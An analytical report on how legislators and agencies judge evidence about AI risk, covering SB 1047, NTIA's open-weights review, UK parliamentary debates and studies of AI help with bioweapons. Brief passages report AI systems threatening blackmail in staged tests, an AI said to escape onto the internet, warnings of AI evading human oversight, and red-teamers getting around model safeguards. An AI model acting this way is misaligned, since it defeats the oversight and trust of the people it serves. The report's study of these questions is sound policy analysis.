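Crowley and colleagues read the bills that the offices introduced over the next six months to see whether their behaviour differed. Of the 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained language about research evidence. The researchers report that 23.3% more of the intervention offices than of the control offices introduced at least one bill with such language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed what offices wrote rather than how much.

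The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the 23.3% increase is relative or in percentage points. Overall, 65% of offices introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were the same size, a relative increase would mean that about 58% of control offices and 72% of intervention offices did so, a gap of 14 points. An increase in percentage points would mean about 54% and 77%. The text also gives no margin of error. With so few offices in the study, the 14-point gap would be a difference of six or seven offices, which could easily be due to chance.

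Research language is also a broad measure, because a bill could qualify by citing a study or by calling for a new one. An office could therefore score well without having relied on any evidence. Researchers in the programme could review or suggest draft text, so they may have written some of the added language themselves. In a later article, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott (2023) argue that the quality of the research terms in a bill matters, and treat direct references to study designs such as randomised trials as a separate category.

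Surveys of the offices' staff gave a weaker result. The intervention offices put 7% more value on research as a way to understand issues (p = 0.04). The trial detected no difference in how much they valued it for developing policy directly, or for justifying and opposing proposals, but it was small enough that it could have missed modest effects. Oddly, the offices wrote more about research in their bills but didn't report valuing it more for making policy. Either the bill language was partly for show, or the aides' answers didn't accurately reflect what they did.

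### Stories and evidence at different stages

Staff say they want reliable evidence, yet state legislative offices engaged with stories about AI at least as readily as with expert information. A click probably reflects a decision about what to read next rather than a judgement about which message is better supported, so an aide who wants good evidence may still open an email with an interesting story in it.

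Experiments on another subject support this explanation. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers emailed legislators fact sheets about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the email included the sender's own story.

*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021), a study of early childcare policy, reports that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support. A campaign that judges its stories by how many people open them could miss an effect like this.

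A less charitable reading is that legislators care less about evidence than they say and would let a good story decide their vote as well. Schiff and Schiff can't rule this out because their measurements ended with the webinar. Zelizer's briefings are some evidence against it, since legislators changed their positions after hearing dry, technical summaries. But none of his groups heard a story, so his experiment can't show whether a story would have worked better.

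The contrast between narrative and expert information is also less sharp than it sounds. The story of Robert Williams's arrest is also a documented case of harm that an aide can look up. A story about people losing control of a future AI system may be just as gripping, but it offers nothing comparable to check, so the success of the Williams email is little reason to expect legislators to treat it the same way.

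### Stated and observed responses

Zelizer thinks his results match what legislators say about relying on one another. Decades ago, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed members of Congress, who said they took cues from colleagues more than half the time. Zelizer found that about three legislators were persuaded by an officemate for every five persuaded by a briefing, and he considers the two figures similar. But Kingdon's interviewees described how often they looked to colleagues, while Zelizer compared the sizes of two effects. The experiment does confirm that legislators take cues from one another, which interviews alone could not do, because like-minded colleagues would often vote together anyway.

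The experiments provide less evidence about the reputation of the source, which staff rank highly. Zelizer came from inside the legislature and every legislator he approached agreed to see him, but he didn't test whether an outsider would get the same response. Every version of the AI emails came from the same think tank. Another trial suggests that offices may struggle to judge a source by email and may need a phone call or a meeting instead. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which state legislators received emails written either by people or by GPT-3, an early language model. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. On education, the machine-written emails did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

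Legislators also say they would like more contact with researchers. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, participants favoured joint workshops, fellowships and advisory boards with universities, and one said it would be great if academics got in touch more often. The congressional trial is the closest test of whether such contact changes anything, and its results tentatively suggest that it does. However, the trial required trained staff and repeated meetings, and Crowley and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not be feasible for groups without existing relationships.

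It isn't clear that anyone has run a comparable experiment on warnings of extreme risk from AI. The more recent work by Jacobson and colleagues was not an experiment. None of the experiments described here tested a forecast of catastrophe, a statement signed by AI scientists or a live demonstration of an AI system. Researchers could test whether a warning about loss of control persuades legislative offices by randomly assigning some to hear it and others to hear about a harm that has already happened, then recording what those offices later put in memos, speeches and bills.

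## Standards that committees and agencies have put in writing

There are no experiments on warnings of catastrophe, so official letters and reports are the most direct record of how institutions judge them. In these documents, members of Congress, peers and civil servants have explained why they did or didn't find such warnings convincing. They knew that companies, campaigners and voters would read their explanations, so a signed letter shows what an institution was willing to say in public, but not what persuaded each of the staff who worked on it.

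### The House science committee's letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, asking it to award research money transparently and on scientific merit, and to brief them on its plans. President Biden had recently ordered a new AI Safety Institute within NIST, which would write guidance on AI risks and pay outside researchers to study them. Three signatories were Republicans, including the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and three were Democrats, including the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023).

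The members had a low opinion of much AI safety research. They complained that:

- its findings were often self-referential
- researchers made claims without giving evidence for them
- other teams could not reproduce the work
- some organisations kept their methods or results secret
- some tests did not measure what researchers claimed they measured
- much of the work had not gone through peer review

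Their footnotes cited examples, including the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the first report on AI and biological attacks by RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government.

The complaint that findings were "often self-referential" was probably fair at the time. Few people worked on AI safety, and many of them posted their findings online for one another instead of submitting them to journals. But small new fields usually cite themselves heavily, and the members gave no figures to support the complaint in the passages they released to the press.

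The extinction statement is a single sentence followed by signatures, so it contains no evidence. But nobody presented it as a research finding. The criticism would apply more fairly to anyone who cited the signatures as if they established how likely extinction was. RAND's first report was a better example of the problem, because it was preliminary and RAND only published fuller results the following month.

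This kind of research is hard to reproduce, partly because companies change or withdraw the models that researchers test. A lawmaker can reasonably give less weight to a result that nobody has repeated, but the companies that control access to the models share the blame. It is harder to judge whether researchers should keep their methods secret. Publishing every detail of how a model helped plan an attack might help an attacker, but readers can't assess a result without seeing how the researcher got it. Letting outside experts see the confidential material could solve much of this problem.

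The complaint about invalid measures has held up best. More than two years after the letter, the second International AI Safety Report still described an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). An invalid test can make a model look too safe as easily as too dangerous, so this complaint should trouble both people who dismiss AI risk and people who warn about it.

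Researchers skip peer review because journals can take longer to review a paper than companies take to replace the model it describes. But the members were right that work improves when experts criticise it and its authors revise it.

The members may have been as concerned about who would get grants as about the quality of the field. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report, connected their letter to RAND's prospects of government funding. It quoted an anonymous AI policy professional who objected to RAND receiving public money while also taking money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process for research partnerships.

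The letter set a standard for government-funded research. The signatories did not say that Congress should ignore a danger until the research met that standard. They warned that developing good tests of AI systems "could itself take years", so a legislature that applied the standard to its own decisions might have to wait years before regulating anything.

### The marginal-risk test

Seven months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to apply a standard of evidence when it considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and modify it.

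NTIA used a "marginal risk analysis", which the law firm Akin explains in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It considered the risks specific to open weights rather than the risks of AI in general. Under this test, if a model could help someone produce a pathogen, that alone wouldn't justify restricting publication of its weights. Officials would also need to know how much more harm the model could do with public weights than if the developer kept them, screened users' requests and closed suspicious accounts. They would then have to weigh that added harm against the benefits of openness, such as wider access for researchers and more competition.

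NTIA concluded that the government should monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for now. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA staff as writing that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even if they could perfectly predict how well future models would perform. The staff also admitted that they could offer little insight into future models.

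When officials can't measure a marginal risk, the outcome depends on their default. NTIA's default was to leave model weights available, so anyone who wanted a restriction had to supply the evidence. The opposite default would have required developers to show that publication was safe, and the same evidence would probably have led to a restriction. The marginal-risk test is useful because it makes people say what they are comparing, but it doesn't settle who has the burden of proof.

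The choice of default is especially important for open weights because a developer can't take them back. NTIA's monitoring plan partly addresses this problem. One of its steps, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, is to measure how long open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones. If the lag is a year, officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model have about a year to act before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The plan fails if the lag is shorter than the time it takes to pass a rule, or if companies don't let officials test the closed models.

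In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI also found limited evidence for restricting open models and recommended that Congress keep monitoring their risks.

### The objections to SB 1047

The argument about evidence intensified in the summer of 2024, when California came close to regulating the largest AI models. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electricity grid, and to take reasonable steps to reduce any such risk.

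Lofgren, who had signed the letter to NIST, wrote to Wiener on 7 August to oppose the bill. In her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she said she supported protection against "demonstrable risks to public safety". She counted discrimination and misinformation among these risks because they were already hurting people. She found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons. She also objected that developers would have to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist, and that there were no standardised tests to confirm that a model could cause a "critical harm".

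Lofgren cited a paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues to support her point that evidence about mass casualties was lacking. They had concluded that existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk of such models, which does not mean that the risk is low. Her footnote linked to a preprint, so an aide who discarded every preprint would have missed the paper, even though a peer-reviewed conference had also accepted it.

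NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical". Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, but this shows only that the harm had not happened yet. The letter also quoted researchers who had concluded that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. That argument addresses loss of control but not misuse, since a person who wanted to make a weapon could supply the intentions and the independence himself.

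Wiener answered Lofgren's letter four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He distanced the bill from "Terminator" scenarios and described the risks as catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons as a possible danger of their own models, and that NIST listed weapons as an area of concern. Like the Idaho legislator who switched from arguing about bias to arguing for transparency, Wiener was moving towards claims that a sceptic could more easily check. But his evidence was not strong either. He relied on a Bloomberg news feature for the claim that models were approaching a dangerous level of biological skill. Neither he nor Lofgren cited a controlled experiment on whether AI helps people plan a biological attack, although researchers had published some earlier that year.

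Both sides had a point about the missing standards. NIST had released a detailed draft of its guidance in July but had not finished it. Wiener argued that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will "never enact any legislation at all". He was exaggerating, because California could have waited for NIST to finish its draft. His better argument was that the bill referred to whatever guidance and industry practice existed at the time, so its requirements could improve as the science did.

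They also disagreed about what harm the bill would do. Lofgren feared that developers would stop publishing open models, because the original developer could be liable when someone else misused one. She also said that a mandatory "kill switch" would discourage entrepreneurs from building products on a model that its developer could turn off. Wiener replied that the bill only required developers to be able to shut down models still in their possession. An aide could have settled that question by reading the bill, without relying on forecasts about AI.

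Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August, as a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats records. They said the bill posed risks to the economy "with very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also wrote to the governor, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Newsom vetoed it in September. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised him and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical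 data".

It is hard to know how much the evidence mattered to the opponents. Lofgren represents San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and a member who expects a bill to hurt local companies has a reason to demand strong proof of the danger. Akerlof and colleagues found that congressional offices mostly use science to support positions they already hold, and "there isn't enough evidence" is a respectable way to express an economic objection. Lofgren's criticisms may still have been right, but she might have opposed the bill because of its cost even if a briefer had answered all of them.

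Newsom next asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They took a broader view of evidence than Lofgren had, including simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and lessons from other industries, as well as harm already observed. They recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders assess models, and that companies report serious incidents. Newsom signed a bill along these lines, also by Wiener, that September. It was much less demanding than SB 1047, so his signing it doesn't show that he had come to accept the evidence he had found insufficient a year earlier.

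### Parliamentary findings on catastrophic risk

The most detailed parliamentary attempt to judge extreme AI risk is *Large language models and generative AI*, which the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published in February 2024. The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. Its report begins with two historical warnings. An 1865 law required someone to walk in front of a motorcar with a red flag, which soon looked absurd. Seatbelts, on the other hand, date from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

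The committee gave "catastrophic" a definition that an aide could use. It borrowed the scale in the government's National Risk Register, on which a catastrophic event kills more than 1,000 people, causes more than 2,000 casualties or costs tens of billions of pounds. The committee then used different time limits for different dangers:

| Kind of risk | The committee's judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|
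| Easier cyberattacks, terrorism, abuse images and disinformation | The most immediate security risks over three years, with minor to moderate effects |
| Catastrophic risk | Not likely within three years, but possible |
| Existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide | Almost certain not to occur within three years, and highly likely not to within ten |

The committee's summary called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said that they must not distract ministers from more immediate problems. The committee had thin evidence for such a confident forecast. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Russell agreed that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but could not say with certainty that the missing abilities would take more than 20 years to develop. The committee also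 cited surveys in which industry respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, and others in which respondents thought it unlikely.

This is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but it is expert opinion about the future, which sceptics object to when campaigners use it. A forecast that nothing will go wrong for ten years is speculative too. The committee also reported that there were no agreed warning indicators for a rapid rise in dangerous capabilities. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had told it that such indicators existed for pandemics but not for AI catastrophes. It's difficult to see how the committee could be so sure that a danger was at least a decade away when officials didn't know what its approach would look like.

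The committee recommended binding rules for catastrophic risk without waiting for a demonstrated harm. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. Lofgren agreed with the committee that nobody could yet measure the danger well, but concluded that California should put its bill aside for further study.

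By January 2026 superintelligence had become a subject of debate in the House of Lords. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI under control. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he based the question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". MI5 was a useful source for a politician because nobody could easily dismiss it as a campaign group. Viscount Camrose, another Conservative, said the warning was partly a reminder that AI was advancing faster than anyone had expected (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). The House of Lords Library had prepared an impartial briefing for the debate, so peers did not have to rely on outside groups.

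Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, called for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee both thanked ControlAI, the campaign group that García Martínez briefed lawmakers for, in the debate on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Peers who already cared about the subject were probably the most likely to speak, so the debate is a poor guide to opinion in the whole House.

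Hunt relied mainly on authority. He cited a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a report in which the government's own AI Security Institute said that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to an irreversible loss of control. He also cited a precedent from the 1980s, when a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, although they could then keep embryos alive for only two. The precedent supports legislating before a technology exists, but Warnock's committee was setting a moral limit on a fairly predictable line of research and did not have to estimate how likely a disaster was.

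Some of the other evidence in the debate was loose. Such slips are easy to make in a four-minute speech, but an opponent's researcher could easily find them. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that in a 2022 survey a majority of AI researchers had given at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He appears to have meant a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 48% did. The Bishop of Hereford said that early experimental examples of "super AI" had threatened their programmers with blackmail. He was probably describing staged tests of ordinary commercial models, which are not superintelligent. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, mentioned an AI programme that had escaped onto the internet but did not name it.

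The peers who doubted the moratorium mostly did so on practical grounds. Neville-Jones agreed that there was "real danger ahead", but thought the United States would block an agreement while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, who sits as an independent, reviewed the disagreement among experts about how close superintelligence is and said a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a consultation on whether to require companies by law to let the AI Security Institute test their models. More evidence of danger would not have addressed either peer's objection.

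Ministers were less definite. On 26 January, the government answered that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were matters of debate (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In the debate on 29 January, the minister rejected a moratorium, arguing that the UK would be safest if it led in developing and using AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). On 3 February, Lord Leong, for the government, acknowledged that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030 (Hansard, 3 February 2026). He promised to legislate "where necessary" (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026), a phrase that does not specify what evidence would make legislation necessary.

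In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee warned that AI could contribute to a financial crisis and called on regulators to run new stress tests, according to CNews' *Парламент Великобритании требует принять меры* (2026), a Russian news report based on the Guardian's account. Regulators already use stress tests to check whether banks would survive a crisis, and people accept that the crisis is hypothetical. This may be why warnings about AI fit more easily into financial regulation than into fields without such a practice.

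Another Commons committee, on business, innovation, science and trade, went further in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. It wanted developers of high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and a new regulator to have the power to pause training or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This would largely reverse NTIA's default, since uncertainty about a system would count against releasing it. The committee also complained that the UK had no definition of unacceptable harm and no risk thresholds. It thought ministers should decide how much risk to accept, with technical evidence from the AI Security Institute.

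In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the chair, Alex Sobel, said that the impact of AI was "hard to accurately predict" and that protection could not wait until the risks to human rights became reality. He treated uncertainty as one reason to act. The committee could also point to some events, including an OpenAI security incident that July, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

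The same month, the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI and data science, saw a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems would emerge within five years. That is well within the ten years that the Lords committee had thought highly likely to pass without an existential disaster, though a superintelligent system could emerge without causing one. NDTV ran the headline *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*, but the sentence it quoted from the institute applied the five years only to the emergence of superintelligence.

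Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed that AI companies report incidents and allow independent experts to assess them. At the time, the AI Security Institute was still "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Cabinet Office had earlier promised policy "grounded in the evidence", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Burnham's proposal is consistent with that promise if an expert's uncertainty counts as evidence, though Lofgren's letter suggests she would not have counted it.

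### How much evidence to require before acting

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to prevent harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that a very high evidentiary standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are easy to document, such as a biased hiring tool, can meet the standard, but diffuse, new or hard-to-measure harms can't. Companies also hold much of the relevant data, so they can keep the public evidence weak and then cite that weakness as a reason not to regulate. The paper compares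 this with the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay action.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. By the mid-1960s researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted how many died of lung cancer. Nobody has comparable data on people losing control of an AI system. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be right, and a fair comparison would include warnings that turned out to be false. The argument about who holds the data is more persuasive, because it applies whether or not the danger is real.

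In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) accept that policy should follow evidence, but argue that it can also produce evidence. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers who probe models for faults. Casper and his co-authors recommend many similar measures. The remaining disagreement is over whether governments should wait for evidence before adopting stricter rules, such as a power to block a release.

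Members of Congress have also asked for better forecasts when the subject was a foreign rival. In a May 2025 letter, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China urged the Commerce Department to expand the AI Safety Institute's work, citing a national security need for "better understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress in AI (House China Committee, 2025). A letter from two members is weak evidence, but it suggests that legislators may be more willing to act on predictions when they think of AI as a matter of national security.

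A simple calculation with invented numbers can show where people disagree. A legislature is considering a rule that would make developers test their models and fix dangerous ones, at a cost of £200 million a year. It can pass the rule now, or wait two years for a study that will establish whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during those two years, with £50 billion of damage. The rule would halve that chance.

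If the danger is real, passing the rule now avoids an expected loss of £2.5 billion (half of 10% of £50 billion). Two years of the rule cost £400 million whether the danger is real or not. Acting now is therefore the better choice if the chance that the danger is real is above 16%, which is £400 million divided by £2.5 billion. Changing one input at a time moves this threshold a great deal:

| Change to the example | Acting now is better if the chance of a real danger is above |
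|---|---|
| No change | 16% |
| A catastrophe would cost £500 billion | 1.6% |
| The rule costs £20 million a year, because developers only have to report their test results, and is just as effective | 1.6% |
| The rule prevents one catastrophe in ten instead of half | 80% |
| If the danger isn't real, the legislature takes another eight years to repeal the rule | 49% |
| A real danger has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the two years | Waiting is always better |

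Lofgren and Wiener could have agreed on how likely AI models were to help someone make a weapon soon and still disagreed about SB 1047. She thought the rule would be expensive and do little good, while he thought it would be cheap because the largest companies had already promised to run the tests. Someone who expects human extinction will rate the damage so high that even a tiny probability justifies a rule. A sceptic may fairly reply that this reasoning would justify almost any rule against any imaginable disaster, and ask for a reason to think the probability isn't even smaller.

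The example also rests on the optimistic assumption that the study will settle the question. If companies refuse to give researchers access, the legislature will face the same choice in two years and will have run the risk for nothing. An expiry date would limit the opposite mistake, which is regulating in response to a false alarm. If the rule lapsed after two years unless legislators voted to renew it, a false alarm would cost £400 million instead of £2 billion, and the 49% threshold would fall back to 16%.

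## How claims about AI and biological weapons held up

The warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon came up in both the letter to NIST and the fight over SB 1047. Congress first heard it as a forecast. Researchers have since tested parts of it in experiments, and their results can be compared with what people told legislators.

### What Congress heard in 2023

The most prominent warning came at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told senators that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. He wrote that some steps take specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI models could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation"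 to the models expected in two to three years, he wrote, suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added suitable guardrails.

These are real hedges, and the description of existing models was modest. The extrapolation is harder to defend. Amodei gave growth rates for the number of chips that companies use to train a model, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. Multiplied together, his figures imply growth of between 30-fold and 8,000-fold over two to three years. That range is very wide, and it covers only the inputs to a model. He gave no figures for how much more the resulting models would help with biology. He also put no number on "substantial risk", so almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

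Senators couldn't check the study. Amodei described it only at "a very coarse level of detail", offered private briefings, and said every official his company had briefed found the results disquieting. Anthropic had a good reason to keep dangerous details confidential. But it could have told the committee how many questions it had asked the models and how often specialists judged the answers correct, which would have helped aides assess the study without making an attack easier.

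According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei left out the condition about guardrails when he spoke. He said AI might fill in all the missing pieces, allowing "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". In the written version, he had said only that more people might gain the "technical capability" for an attack. He was summarising a long document in a few minutes, the senators had the full text, and he did mention that Anthropic had added protections to its own models.

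Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had also shortened the forecast by then, saying in his opening statement that some witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away and adding, "It may be shorter". A risk that might arise in two to three years if developers took no precautions was now described as a danger that would arrive within two. Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* that senators of both parties expressed alarm.

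A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already attracted attention that summer. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how students who weren't scientists asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four pathogens and offered advice on obtaining them. The paper concludes that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify them.

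One hour of chatbot answers can't support that conclusion. No comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise didn't measure how much risk the chatbots added. It also didn't establish whether a student could have acted on the advice. The students did show that chatbots would discuss the subject and produce relevant-looking information, which was worth knowing in 2023.

The exercise still attracted wide attention. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe a news story in the journal Science, followed by a "slew" of other reports that helped bring the subject to policymakers at the highest levels. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, warned before his AI summit that November that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. President Biden's executive order included a plan to investigate the danger.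 It's impossible to say how much the exercise influenced either of them, because OpenAI had published its own concerns that spring and Amodei had testified in July.

RAND's first report, published in October 2023, was the most cautious of the three. Its researchers posed as attackers and questioned language models about fictional scenarios. The models gave no explicit instructions for making a weapon but did offer guidance that could help someone plan an attack, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. RAND called the findings preliminary and wrote that the "operational impact is a subject for future research". The report also suggested that AI might allow attacks to succeed that had once failed for lack of information, and a reader could easily remember this possibility and forget that the findings were preliminary.

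### The first controlled studies

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether a language model helps attackers more than the internet already does, a question RAND had left open. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two language models available in the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored every plan from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

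Plans written with a language model scored 3.30 on average, and those written without one scored 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

This is a null result, meaning that the study did not detect an effect. A null result shows that an effect is absent or small only if the study was large enough to detect a bigger one, and this one had only 12 teams. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a language model to about 0.8 points better. A plan that scored 3.5 would still have been bad with another 0.8 points, but the improvement would not have been trivial.

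Differences between the teams seem to have mattered more than access to AI. RAND added three teams with unusual mixes of experience. Two knew little about either biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, got the highest score. However, its members relied mostly on published scientific papers. Fewer experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

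One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the study tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Amodei had warned about more capable models, two or three years later, without adequate safeguards. A null result for restricted models in 2023 therefore doesn't contradict his warning. The result counts heavily against the conclusion of the MIT exercise, however, because that conclusion was about the chatbots available at the time.

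Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and they advised governments to keep watching. They also got one figure wrong. Terrorists used a biological weapon in 36 of the 209,706 attacks in a database covering 50 years, which the report gives as 0.0001 percent. The correct figure is about 0.017 percent, some 170 times higher. Such attacks are extremely rare either way, but if an aide had put the printed figure into a speech, an opponent could easily have corrected it.

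OpenAI published its own study at around the same time, with biology experts and students as participants. It found that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, gave "at most a mild uplift" in how accurately they answered questions about creating a biological threat, according to *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF is a think tank that argues against early regulation of AI. ITIF also quotes a 2024 finding by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, that language models do "not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon".

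The commission's finding may have carried more weight on Capitol Hill than either experiment. Congress had created the commission, and an aide could repeat its finding in one sentence. But a commission's judgement about existing models goes out of date as quickly as an experiment does.

### Critics of the warnings

Some researchers had objected before any controlled results came out. More than half a dozen sceptics in AI and biosecurity spoke to Politico for a late 2023 article, which another site republished as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the material in one bioweapons study was "stuff that you can literally Google". Two biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. They asked for anonymity because their organisations receive money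 from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, with many focusing on AI and pandemics.

Raji's objection was good, and RAND's experiment soon supported it. The two anonymous researchers went beyond the evidence when they included future models. A lack of evidence about a model that hasn't been built is unavoidable and can't show that the model will be harmless.

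Another anonymous researcher complained that Washington had "skipped entirely" over research into whether there is a risk at all. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that critics had once called his foundation's work on pandemics speculative too, and that data on catastrophes that haven't happened is always limited. He had a point, but COVID-19 was a weak precedent because epidemiologists already had records of many earlier pandemics, while in 2023 there was no record of AI helping anyone to cause one.

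In an article sponsored by a US State Department bureau, Lentzos and colleagues argued that anyone with above-average search skills can already find most of the information a chatbot provides, and that information is not the main obstacle. Living organisms behave unpredictably, they argued, so a would-be attacker needs long practice at handling them. If biological weapons were easy to develop, more governments and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Their argument implies that an AI model matters only if it helps people with hands-on laboratory work, so that is the effect for researchers to measure next.

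ITIF used the new results to argue that alarmed experts had nearly led Congress into premature regulation. It said experts had now concluded that language models do not significantly enhance anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack. This was also an overstatement, because RAND had found no detectable difference among only 12 teams and had warned that future models might be different. ITIF quoted Amodei's forecast, including its condition about guardrails and its time frame of "the next few years", but treated tests of 2023 models as evidence against it.

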